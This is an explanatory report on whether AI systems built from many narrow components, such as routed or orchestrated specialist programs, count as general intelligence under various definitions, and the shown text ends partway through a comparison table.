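# Whether systems built from many narrow components count as general intelligence

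## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI with roughly the breadth of ability of a human being. Before the large language models of the 2020s, most AI programs were narrow, meaning that each did one kind of task, often very well, and could do little else. Some narrow programs translate text, some predict the shapes into which proteins fold, and some play chess better than any person. Suppose someone puts one of each on a computer and adds software that passes each request to the right program. To the user, this looks like one machine that can do all three tasks. Is the whole system generally intelligent? If three programs are too few, would three thousand be enough, or does generality require a single system with a general ability to learn and reason?

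### Three questions in one

People who disagree about whether a system built from many narrow components is generally intelligent are often answering different questions. They may be asking which tasks the whole system can do and how well, whether it relies on one mechanism or many, or which programs and people count as part of it.

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, argues that AGI should be defined by what a system can do, regardless of the process it uses. If that is right, learning that a capable system consists of twenty separate programs should not change whether it counts as AGI. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a way of reaching answers would want to know how the system works before deciding.

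Whether a system counts as general can depend entirely on where we draw its boundary. Morris and colleagues have a category for things that are general but not AI, and their example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where software hands out small tasks to human workers. The software and the workers together can do almost anything that people can do at a keyboard, but the software alone can only list and assign the tasks.

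Commercial products raise the same difficulty. A model is one trained network, while a system is everything that produces the answer, including tools, memory and other models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a "unified system" with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and software that chooses between them. OpenAI planned to merge these abilities into a single model later. That merger would change how GPT-5 is built but might not change what it can do, so someone who calls only the merged version generally intelligent is judging it by how it is built.

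### Where the term comes from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, made the first known use of "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on how new technologies could upset the military balance. He meant AI systems that were at least as complex and fast as a human brain, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could take a person's place in almost any industrial or military operation. They did not have to imitate the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in work such as running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

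AI researchers came up with the term independently. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, and Goertzel asked friends for a title. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The working title had been "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea. But its opposite, "weak AI", poorly describes a chess computer as good as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" to mean something else, related to whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

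The editors chose the word "general" to mark a contrast with narrow AI, which leaves open whether a general system has to be one program. Goertzel also concedes that the word is too strong, because every real system will solve some kinds of problems better than others, though some systems are more general than others.

### Breadth and level of skill

George Musser separates generality from level of intelligence in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article prompted by OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent. He contrasts a pocket calculator, which beats every human at multiplication but can do nothing outside arithmetic, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate yet general.

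Morris and colleagues turn the distinction into a grid, with levels of performance as the rows and "narrow" and "general" as the columns. "Competent" means at least as good as the median adult who has the skill in question, "expert" means the 90th percentile, "exceptional" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. They rate AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the chess program Stockfish as superhuman and narrow. They rate the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only "emerging", the lowest level of AI performance. Other writers make the same distinction. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates the Go program AlphaGo as superhuman at Go and not even competent at anything else, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) does not count a system as superintelligent if it excels in only one domain.

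Joining programs together adds breadth but not necessarily skill. A machine that contains Stockfish and AlphaFold plays chess exactly as well as Stockfish does. Whether the added breadth makes the machine "general" depends partly on the scale. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to a grid with only two columns for generality and propose five degrees, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. On a graded scale, it is hard to deny that a system of twenty programs is more general than one program. The harder disagreement is over whether adding programs can ever produce human breadth, and whether breadth gained this way is what people mean by general intelligence.

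### Routers and orchestrators

A narrow component is a program or model that performs well on one limited class of tasks and poorly or not at all outside it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI, adds that narrow AI cannot transfer what it has learned to other tasks. An ensemble is any system made of several narrow components, however they are joined. Statisticians use the word more strictly, for models that all answer the same question so that their answers can be combined.

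A router is software that inspects a request, sends it to one component, such as a program or model, and returns the result. GPT-5's router based its choice on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools and any explicit user preference, such as an instruction to think hard. A cascade is a related arrangement that tries a cheap model first and calls a stronger one if a check suggests the first answer is poor.

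An orchestrator also splits tasks and combines results. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) presents one and explains that a router is not enough for complex work because it sends the entire request to one expert, even when the request has several parts. The paper's orchestrator plans subtasks, some of which depend on the results of others, and assigns each one separately.

Routers and teams of agents go wrong in different ways. Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, reviewed 2,289 studies of how AI systems allocate work. Among routers, a leading problem was miscalibration, where the system's confidence in an answer does not match its accuracy. In teams of agents, errors spread because a mistake in an early step becomes the input to a later one. The review also gives reason for caution about how well orchestration works. Of the orchestration comparisons that Mai and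 colleagues appraised, 48% had a high risk of bias, against 38% across the whole review, and many of the studies compared a team of agents only with a single agent, not with another way of dividing the work.

Products with orchestrators are already on sale. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Perplexity's agent, Computer, could send the parts of a task to 19 different models, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the orchestrator. Computer's breadth is no evidence that narrow components can add up to a general system, because Claude Opus 4.6 can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject without the other models.

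### Why a mixture of experts is something else

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts networks, and the name suggests a committee of specialists. The mechanism is different. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes the list through a stack of layers. In a mixture-of-experts network, some layers contain several parallel blocks, the experts, together with a small router of their own. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the arithmetic. For a token x, the router multiplies x by a table of learned weights to get one score hᵢ for each expert, and converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

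gᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

It then keeps only the k experts with the largest shares. If Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from the token, the output of the layer is the weighted sum over those k experts:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Each such layer makes a new selection for every token, so a single sentence may pass through hundreds of combinations. The design is meant to save computation, since a network of this type can use as little as 2 to 15% of its parameters on any one token.

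An expert in this sense is not a narrow component, because it cannot do a task, such as translating a letter, by itself. It takes in half-processed numbers from the layer below and passes its results to the layer above. The experts also learn together. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the modern form of the design, trained the experts, the router and the rest of the network jointly, using the same errors to correct them all.

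The experts do not divide the work by subject either. Lasy and colleagues took the twenty text features that best predicted when a given expert would be active and assigned each to one of about fifty clusters by meaning. The features of an expert in medicine should all fall in one cluster, while twenty random features should fall in about 16.6. The average was 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so the typical expert handles a mixture of weakly related features. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, find more order and describe experts as specialists in very small operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Neither group found the broad subject specialists that the name "expert" suggests.

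*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a borderline case between an ensemble of specialists and a single model. The researchers trained experts separately on seven bodies of text, including news, computer code and mathematics, then merged them into one mixture-of-experts model without further joint training. The merged model scored 41% better on average than the public model from which they started, and it improved on some tests where none of the seven bodies of text had helped individually. However, each expert had learned alongside a frozen copy of that public model and shared its other layers. Without this common starting point during training, the experts became too different to merge well. FlexOlmo is therefore closer to a single model with replaceable parts than to a set of programs that could each work alone.

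### Four example systems

This report tests each definition and argument against the same four imaginary systems. All four start from the same twenty specialist programs. One translates, one plays chess, one predicts protein structures, one picks out names, numbers and sequences from text, and the other sixteen are equally limited. The software that joins them is also narrow. It can match a request to the programs' inputs and outputs, but it cannot do the work itself. Without this restriction, the planner could be a broad language model, as in Perplexity's product, and that model could supply the generality that the example is meant to test.

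| System | What joins the programs | A task it can do | The next task, which defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A person chooses which program to use | Translate a Portuguese letter | Work through a mixed inbox overnight with nobody present |
| Routed system | Software sends each task to one program | Work through that inbox | Find the protein sequence in a Portuguese paper and predict its structure |
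| Orchestrated system | A planner splits tasks, passes results between programs and keeps a shared memory | Get from that paper to the structure | Play a newly invented board game well, given its rules |
| Extensible system | The same planner, which can also build or train a new component | Learn and play that game | Calm a quarrel between two neighbours this afternoon |

In the collection, a person decides which program suits each task. Without that person, the tasks in the inbox would not get done, even though one of the programs could handle each of them. OpenAI moved from manual selection to routing in August 2025, when GPT-5's router replaced a menu of models that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess" (Fortune, 2025). The models on that menu were broad, but the choice likewise moved from a person to the system.

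The routed system fails on the Portuguese paper because it can choose a program only once. It sends the paper to the translator and returns a good English translation, but the user wanted a protein structure. The orchestrated system has the paper translated, passes the text to the program that extracts sequences, stores the sequence in its memory and sends it to the structure predictor. The individual programs are no better than before, so the gain comes entirely from using them in order.

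Running the twenty programs in the right order does not help with the new board game, because none of them can do any part of the task, however it is divided. The chess program can play only chess. The extensible system can turn the rules into a simulator, train a new program by having it play against itself many thousands of times, and keep the result as a twenty-first component. It cannot do the same for the quarrel, because there is no score to train on and no supply of practice quarrels, and the neighbours want help by this afternoon. A system that built components faster and had more material to train on might come closer to handling the quarrel. Eric Drexler's model of general intelligence as a large set of services, one of which makes new services, depends on how far such improvements can go.

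The difference between the orchestrated and the extensible system matters to several definitions. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. The extensible system acquires a skill when it masters the game, but none of the original twenty programs has learned anything. Whether this counts as learning by the system depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

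Some arguments about AI risk assume a single system that pursues its own goals, and they may need to change if general ability can come from many parts with no shared goals. Laws and contracts that refer to AGI, or that set limits for each model, may or may not cover an ensemble depending on whether people count it as general intelligence.

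## What do the main definitions of general intelligence say about ensembles?

People can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because their definitions measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the common claim that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim held only under definitions that measure task performance alone. It failed under those that measure how efficiently a system learns, and it could not be settled under an economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose and scored all the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight today, but the number of tasks a system can do is still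 a different quantity from the rate at which it learns new ones.

Anyone can widen an ensemble's range by adding programs to it, even if the ensemble learns nothing.

### Reward across every environment

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives the most general definition based on performance. It condenses many expert definitions into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It then expresses this definition as a formula.

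The setting is a loop between an agent and an environment. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well things are going. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern. The agent's score is

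Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

and the symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, or "policy": a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is one environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
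- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit in the environment's description. An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a twenty-bit description about one millionth. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to build in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Under this weighting, an agent that looks for simple patterns first will do well on average.

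No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can compute the score exactly, but it still serves as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, takes inspiration from the score but uses "AGI" informally for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The paper also allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. To avoid distinguishing individuals from collectives, it sets the bar for superintelligence at outperforming large groups of human experts.

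An ensemble fits the formula without any adjustment. Let h be the history so far, let πᵢ be program number i, and let r be the router's rule for choosing a program. The routed system is then

π_routed(h) = π_r(h)(h)

where r(h) is the number of the program that the router picks. The right-hand side takes in a history and gives out an action, which is all that a policy has to do. An orchestrator needs a longer expression, because it also keeps intermediate results in memory, but those results depend on the history as well, so the whole is again one policy. Two systems that act identically in every environment therefore have identical scores, even if one is a single network and the other is twenty programs and a planner. Legg and Hutter even list a human pushing buttons on a keyboard among the things that π could be. According to *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), the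 name "universal" refers to this wide application, to humans, animals and machines alike.

A system that is eligible for a score can still score poorly. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It gets a high reward at chess, but chess has a tiny weight because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in other environments. They compare it with a very crude learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten, this learner repeats the action that has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. It scores higher than Deep Blue because very many simple environments contain some pattern it can exploit.

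The same reasoning applies to twenty specialists. Suppose each specialist's task needs at least 1,000 bits to describe. Each specialist can add at most 2^(−1000) to the total, so all twenty can add at most 20 × 2^(−1000). A single environment with a ten-bit description has more than 10^296 times that weight. So the routed system scores far below a simple program that learns, even on a measure that does not depend on how a system is built.

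That result comes largely from the weighting, which favours simple environments over the ones people live in. Legg and Hutter concede that they do not know how well a human would score, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the senses.

### Paid work, levels and faculties

More practical definitions restrict the tasks to ones that people care about. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The definition doesn't mention mechanism and uses the plural "systems", so an ensemble could qualify. The collection cannot, because it does nothing until a person picks a program. The routed and orchestrated systems are autonomous enough, but their twenty kinds of task make up a small part of all paid work. The extensible system could qualify if it eventually learned to do most paid work, but learning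 the board game would bring it little closer.

Morris and colleagues approve of the charter's focus on performance but point out that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. Settling the quarrel between neighbours, for example, is paid work for a professional mediator but not for a friend.

The charter also provides no test for deciding when a system counts as AGI, which became clear when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that OpenAI thought the model likely marked the start of AGI as the charter defines it. On the same day, Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the company was not officially calling Astra AGI, although its president, Greg Brockman, personally thought "we're there".

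Levels of AGI, the framework by Morris and colleagues, rates systems on both performance and breadth, and its standard for breadth is strict. The narrow column of its grid covers a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", so the routed and orchestrated systems belong there even if they do twenty such tasks well. Smart speakers such as Siri and Alexa are also in that column, although they handle many kinds of request. A system's rating in the general column depends on the minimum level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so superhuman chess does not make up for failure on other tasks.

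The general column requires learning and other metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to ask a person for help. The orchestrated system cannot learn new tasks. The extensible system can, which brings it closer to general, but it still can neither do nor learn many ordinary cognitive tasks. The collection and its user together resemble the framework's "general non-AI", because the generality comes from the person.

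Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. An evaluator would test the system on many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and plot where the system falls in the human range, producing a profile of ten scores. These faculties differ from the ten domains of the AGI Score, a test that Dan Hendrycks and others based on a psychological theory of human abilities.

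In their framework, Burnell and colleagues explicitly recommend testing "the system as a whole, including any built-in tools or modules". Testing the core model alone may be difficult, because companies often keep the inner workings of their products secret and the parts may be hard to separate, and its score would not show how the product performs in use. They admit that testing the whole system has awkward results. A model's intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator, and a system with a search engine can pass a test of historical memory without remembering any history. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the human test-takers the same tools.

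Under these rules, the orchestrated system would lose no marks for consisting of separate programs, but it would still do badly. The tasks should be kept private from the developers so that they cannot install a program for each one, and a chess program is little help in a reasoning test that does not involve chess. The planner and the shared memory would earn some credit for planning and remembering, but the system has nothing that could count as social cognition.

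Burnell and colleagues divide the learning faculty into six kinds of learning, and the extensible system has some of them. It learns from rewards and by practice. It cannot learn by watching someone else do a task, and nothing in its design suggests that it could form a new concept from a few examples.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block raised an objection to definitions of intelligence based on performance. He imagined a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. The machine has an enormous table that lists a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a given point. It finds the right row and prints the reply. Such a machine would talk like an intelligent person, yet it seems to have no intelligence.

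Nobody could build Block's machine, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^200 possible strings of fifty words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. If it is unintelligent, then intelligence must involve something besides performance.

Legg and Hutter accept that an absurdly large table could count as intelligent. An agent with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems, and they do not care whether it uses such a table or a clever algorithm. *Universal Intelligence* also reports a different answer from David Dowe, who would require a machine taking the Turing test to have a compressed representation of its subject. A rule for adding numbers is a compressed representation of arithmetic, unlike a list of every possible sum. This condition would rule out Block's table but still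 allow machines that work out their replies.

A routed system can partly resemble Block's machine, since its router looks up a program as the machine looks up a sentence. But the chess program works out good moves in positions that nobody has stored, so it meets Dowe's condition within chess. The system does not meet that condition across subjects, because each new kind of task requires another program.

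Legg and Hutter have a similar worry about IQ tests. These tests rely on the assumption that the test taker is not "simply a collection of specialised algorithms" for answering common IQ questions. That assumption is safe for a human, or even an ape, but not for a computer. Such a collection might score well on an IQ test and be nearly useless at anything else. They object to the test being too short, not to the machine being a collection, and their solution is to test the machine on everything.

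Requiring the machine to learn something new during the test would not exclude Block's machine either. Its table has a row for every possible conversation, including those in which the judge explains a new game and starts to play, and the rows that follow can contain good moves. To the judge, the machine would appear to have learned the game. The only evidence that it has not is that somebody wrote all the moves into the table beforehand.

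### Definitions by learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, makes that history part of the definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks. The measure takes into account the system's priors (what it had built in at the start), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from what it has already met. Chollet's full definition uses the mathematics of program length. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) gives a simpler version, which amounts to

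intelligence ≈ speed of acquiring new skills ÷ (experience + knowledge + built-in structure)

Skill by itself is therefore no evidence of intelligence. Chollet argues that with unlimited priors or unlimited training, developers can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but can hardly generalise. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) likewise says that enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason.

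Ensembles are a clear case of skill supplied by developers. When a developer adds a twenty-first program to the routed system, the system can do more but has learned nothing, because all the work that went into the new program counts as built-in structure. Block's machine is the extreme case, with complete skill and no learning. The orchestrated system deserves slightly more credit because it can work out a sequence of steps that nobody programmed, such as getting from a Portuguese paper to a protein structure. This is a modest kind of generalisation from old skills to a new combination.

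The extensible system does acquire skills, so the question is how efficiently. Suppose a person becomes a decent player of the new board game after 20 games, while the extensible system needs 20,000 games against itself to reach the same level. If both started with the same prior knowledge, the system would be one-thousandth as efficient. In reality they start with very different knowledge, which is why Chollet wants general AI to have priors similar to a human's before anyone compares the two.

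Some readers think this definition leaves something out. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence comes down to the efficiency of acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, not a process. On that view, a person's intelligence includes what they can already work out, however they acquired the ability.

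In 1995 Pei Wang, another AI researcher, proposed a related definition of intelligence as a system's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". This means the system lacks some of the facts it needs and has too little time or computing power to consider everything. The extensible system adapts well in the opposite conditions, with complete rules, a simulator and time for thousands of practice games. The neighbours' quarrel is closer to the conditions Wang describes, and the system fails there, so it does worse by Wang's definition than by Chollet's.

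Legg and Hutter object that the condition about resources is either superfluous or wrong. If all real systems have limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention the limit. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent merely because they had plenty of power. A rat with human-level abilities also wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

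The rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size. It is a weaker argument against considering resources at all, because Block's machine shows that two systems can behave alike even though one worked out its answers and the other was given them. The resources that went into a system are often the best evidence of which kind it is. Legg and Hutter's own score ignores computing power but still partly reflects resource use, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards along the way and scores lower.

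A definition that requires efficiency would count against single models as well as ensembles. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet. He said it would be more compact than a person, would have read less, and would learn and reason better.

### Doubts about human generality

Most of these definitions use human breadth as a yardstick, but some researchers deny that human intelligence is general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world. Chess feels harder than walking, but it proved much easier for computers. Ordinary software easily beats Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever. Other animals can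 find their way by echolocation, which people cannot do at a high level. The paper argues that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected this argument in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to excel in every possible environment, which nobody claims people have. He considers the brain general in the way a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no one has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

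Both positions have a weakness when applied to ensembles. Carlsen's defeats show that people have limited skill at chess, not that their range of abilities is narrow. People can learn chess even though it played no part in human evolution, which is some evidence of breadth. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, an ordinary computer running a search program for long enough would qualify, and so would the extensible system once it could write any program, so the standard cannot distinguish a brain from an ensemble. Human breadth can still serve as a benchmark under realistic limits on time and memory, whether or not "general" is the best word for it.

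Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that nobody could build a truly general system. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best on every problem, and add that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. Legg and Hutter had already answered the first point. The theorem assumes that all problems have equal weight, while their measure gives simple environments much more. This weighting also weakens the argument about energy. Because the weights add up to no more than one, a finite number of environments accounts for nearly the whole score, and an agent can neglect the rest and lose little of its score.

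Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns a new task. They recommend building the best available specialists and combining them where necessary, since an AI that predicts protein structures doesn't also need to do laundry. This proposal is the most favorable to ensembles as a design, but a fixed set of specialists wouldn't meet its definition because it doesn't adapt.

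Part of their evidence for specialisation is weak. They point to specialisation within mixture-of-experts models, but Lasy and colleagues did not find that these models contain the broad subject specialists an ensemble would need.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time, such as GPT-4, were already AGI. According to Morris and colleagues, their case was that these models could discuss a wide range of topics, perform many tasks, work in several languages and learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but reply that a model must also perform well enough, for example by writing code and doing mathematics reliably.

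Developers train a language model on one narrow-looking task, predicting the next word. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that nobody can do this task well without knowing a great deal about the world, and that mastering it makes a broader capacity possible. He also noted that current models can call on other computational modules where they are weak. The result is an ensemble of sorts, in which the language model supplies the generality and the other modules fill its gaps. If Agüera y Arcas is right, adding one language model to a system that routes tasks to narrow specialists would increase its generality more than adding any number of further specialists.

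### The verdicts side by side

The table applies each definition to the four example systems, with the software that joins the programs kept narrow.

| Definition | Collection | Routed system | Orchestrated system | Extensible system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Very low without the person | Very low | Very low | Higher if it learns quickly enough |
| Most economically valuable work | No, not autonomous | No, too few tasks | No, too few tasks | Not yet, but possible |
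| Levels of AGI | Narrow; "general non-AI" with the person | Narrow | Narrow | Partly meets the learning condition; too few tasks |
| Ten cognitive faculties | Large gaps | Large gaps | Some planning and memory | Some learning as well; no social cognition |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | None | None | Slight, from new combinations | Real but low |
| Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | No | No | Hardly any | Only when data and time are plentiful |
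| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | No | No | No | Suitable design, too few tasks |
| Open-ended ability of language models | No | No | No | No, unless it can take on open-ended requests |

None of the four systems is currently generally intelligent under any definition in the table. The reasons differ, however, so the definitions could give different results if the systems grew. If the routed system had ten thousand programs instead of twenty, it might outperform people at most paid work, and it would then be AGI under OpenAI's charter. Under Chollet's definition, it would be no more intelligent than before, because people outside the system did all the learning.

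The extensible system narrows this gap. When it learns the board game, it can do one more task and has acquired the skill itself, so the same event counts under both kinds of definition. More fundamentally, the two kinds converge because a system can perform well over a wide enough range of tasks only by learning. Legg and Hutter make this connection starting from performance. They write that solving a hard problem at once is often a matter of experience, and that solving it after a very long time may take nothing more than trying every possibility, so intelligence lies in adapting as quickly as the problem allows.

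AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, is a learning algorithm. *From AGI to ASI* therefore concludes that it is fairer to compare AIXI with a model's design and training method together, judged over a lifetime of tasks, than with a finished model. The routed system is a finished model in this sense, while the extensible system includes its own training method.

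The definitions still differ on how much the efficiency of learning matters. Suppose two extensible systems become equally good at the same tasks, one after 20 practice games for each new game and the other after 20,000. If both do most paid work better than people, the charter treats them alike. Chollet's measure rates the first as far more intelligent. Under Wang's definition, it matters whether the slower system could have managed with the time and computing power it actually had. Universal intelligence gives the slower system a lower score only for the rewards it misses while practising.

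It is also unclear whether the part that builds new components counts as narrow. Its job is simple for a board game, because the rules define the legal moves and the winner. For most other tasks, someone has to decide what counts as success, find suitable training material and notice when the training has gone wrong. A builder that could do all this for almost any task would be hard to describe as narrow.

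## Must general intelligence belong to a single system?

None of these definitions says that a general system must be one thing rather than many. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has a question that does. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks when someone will announce a single "unified" software system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test hard enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chat programs that judges mistake for people
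- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" means
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play

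"Unified" means integrated enough that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or identify objects while playing the game. It must not be "cobbled together" from sub-systems that each specialise in one such task. Four specialist systems behind a router could therefore pass all four tests and still not meet the criteria.

### How forecasters read the rule

Forecasters disagree about how much this rule excludes. A market on the betting site Manifold, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, was based on the Metaculus question, although its creator planned to settle it by expert opinion. One trader bet on "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified system" requirement. Another thought AI had met every condition except the Turing test and unification, and called unification "somewhat subjective".

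Critics have also found a gap in the wording. A developer could train one neural network on exactly these four tasks. With no separate sub-systems, it would seem unified, but it might be useless at a fifth task. Defenders of the question reply that the rule requires a system "applicable to many problems", which this network would not be. Both sides have a point, because the rule requires a system to be both unified and broad, and it can be either without the other.

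Requiring a single system also makes the answer depend on what developers choose to build. One forecaster mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine language tasks and video games in one system. After DeepMind did so in 2022 with Gato, one network that could chat and play Atari games, the forecaster moved their estimate from 2034 to 2026.

The question was still open in the second half of 2026. The median forecast from about 1,800 Metaculus forecasters was 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. Earlier in the year, the median was June 2028. The likely obstacles are the unity rule, the limit on SAT exams in the training data, and the need for somebody to run all four tests on one system. A Manifold trader remarked that nobody is going to remove SAT questions from a training run just to satisfy Metaculus. School mathematics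 can hardly be an obstacle, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

### What could make many parts one system

The simplest test is whether the parts share one interface, but this is too weak to show that they form a single system. Someone using GPT-5 types into the same box whichever model replies, and the routed, orchestrated and extensible systems would also look like one system to a user. A hotel guest can likewise order a meal, a taxi or a doctor at the same reception desk, and nobody concludes that the cook, the driver and the doctor are one system in any interesting sense.

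Common control is more demanding, since something inside the system has to decide which part acts. GPT-5's router does this. The day after the launch in August 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the switch between models had failed for part of the previous day, which had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. The models hadn't changed, so the router affected how capable the product seemed. But a router makes only one choice and doesn't control what happens afterward.

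Shared memory lets one part of a system use what another has found, as when the orchestrated system deals with the Portuguese paper. But shared memory alone cannot be enough to make the parts a single system, since two strangers who edit the same online encyclopedia have a shared memory and may have nothing else in common.

Joint training is the sharpest difference between single networks and ensembles. The parts of a mixture-of-experts network are trained together, while the twenty specialists were not. GPT-5 falls in between, because OpenAI kept training the router on how people used the product, including when they switched models by hand, but the models behind it were separate. However, this test depends on a system's past. If engineers copied a jointly trained network by setting every number directly, the copy would fail the test even though it would do everything the original does.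 Joint training is better treated as a reason to expect that a system's parts will work well together.

Metaculus's own examples suggest also testing whether the system can report on what its parts are doing. The planner in the orchestrated system can list the steps it took because it stores them, but it cannot explain a chess move because the chess program gives it only the move. A developer could add a commentator that writes a plausible explanation for any move, but the explanation would not be based on how the chess program chose it. An examiner could expose this by making the chess program overvalue knights and checking whether the commentary changes accordingly.

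Finally, a collection of components might count as a single system if, without outside help, it can carry out tasks that require several of those components. This test bears most directly on intelligence because a system that fails it cannot do certain tasks, whereas the other tests mostly concern how a system is arranged.

| Test | Collection | Routed system | Orchestrated system | Extensible system |
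|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interface | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
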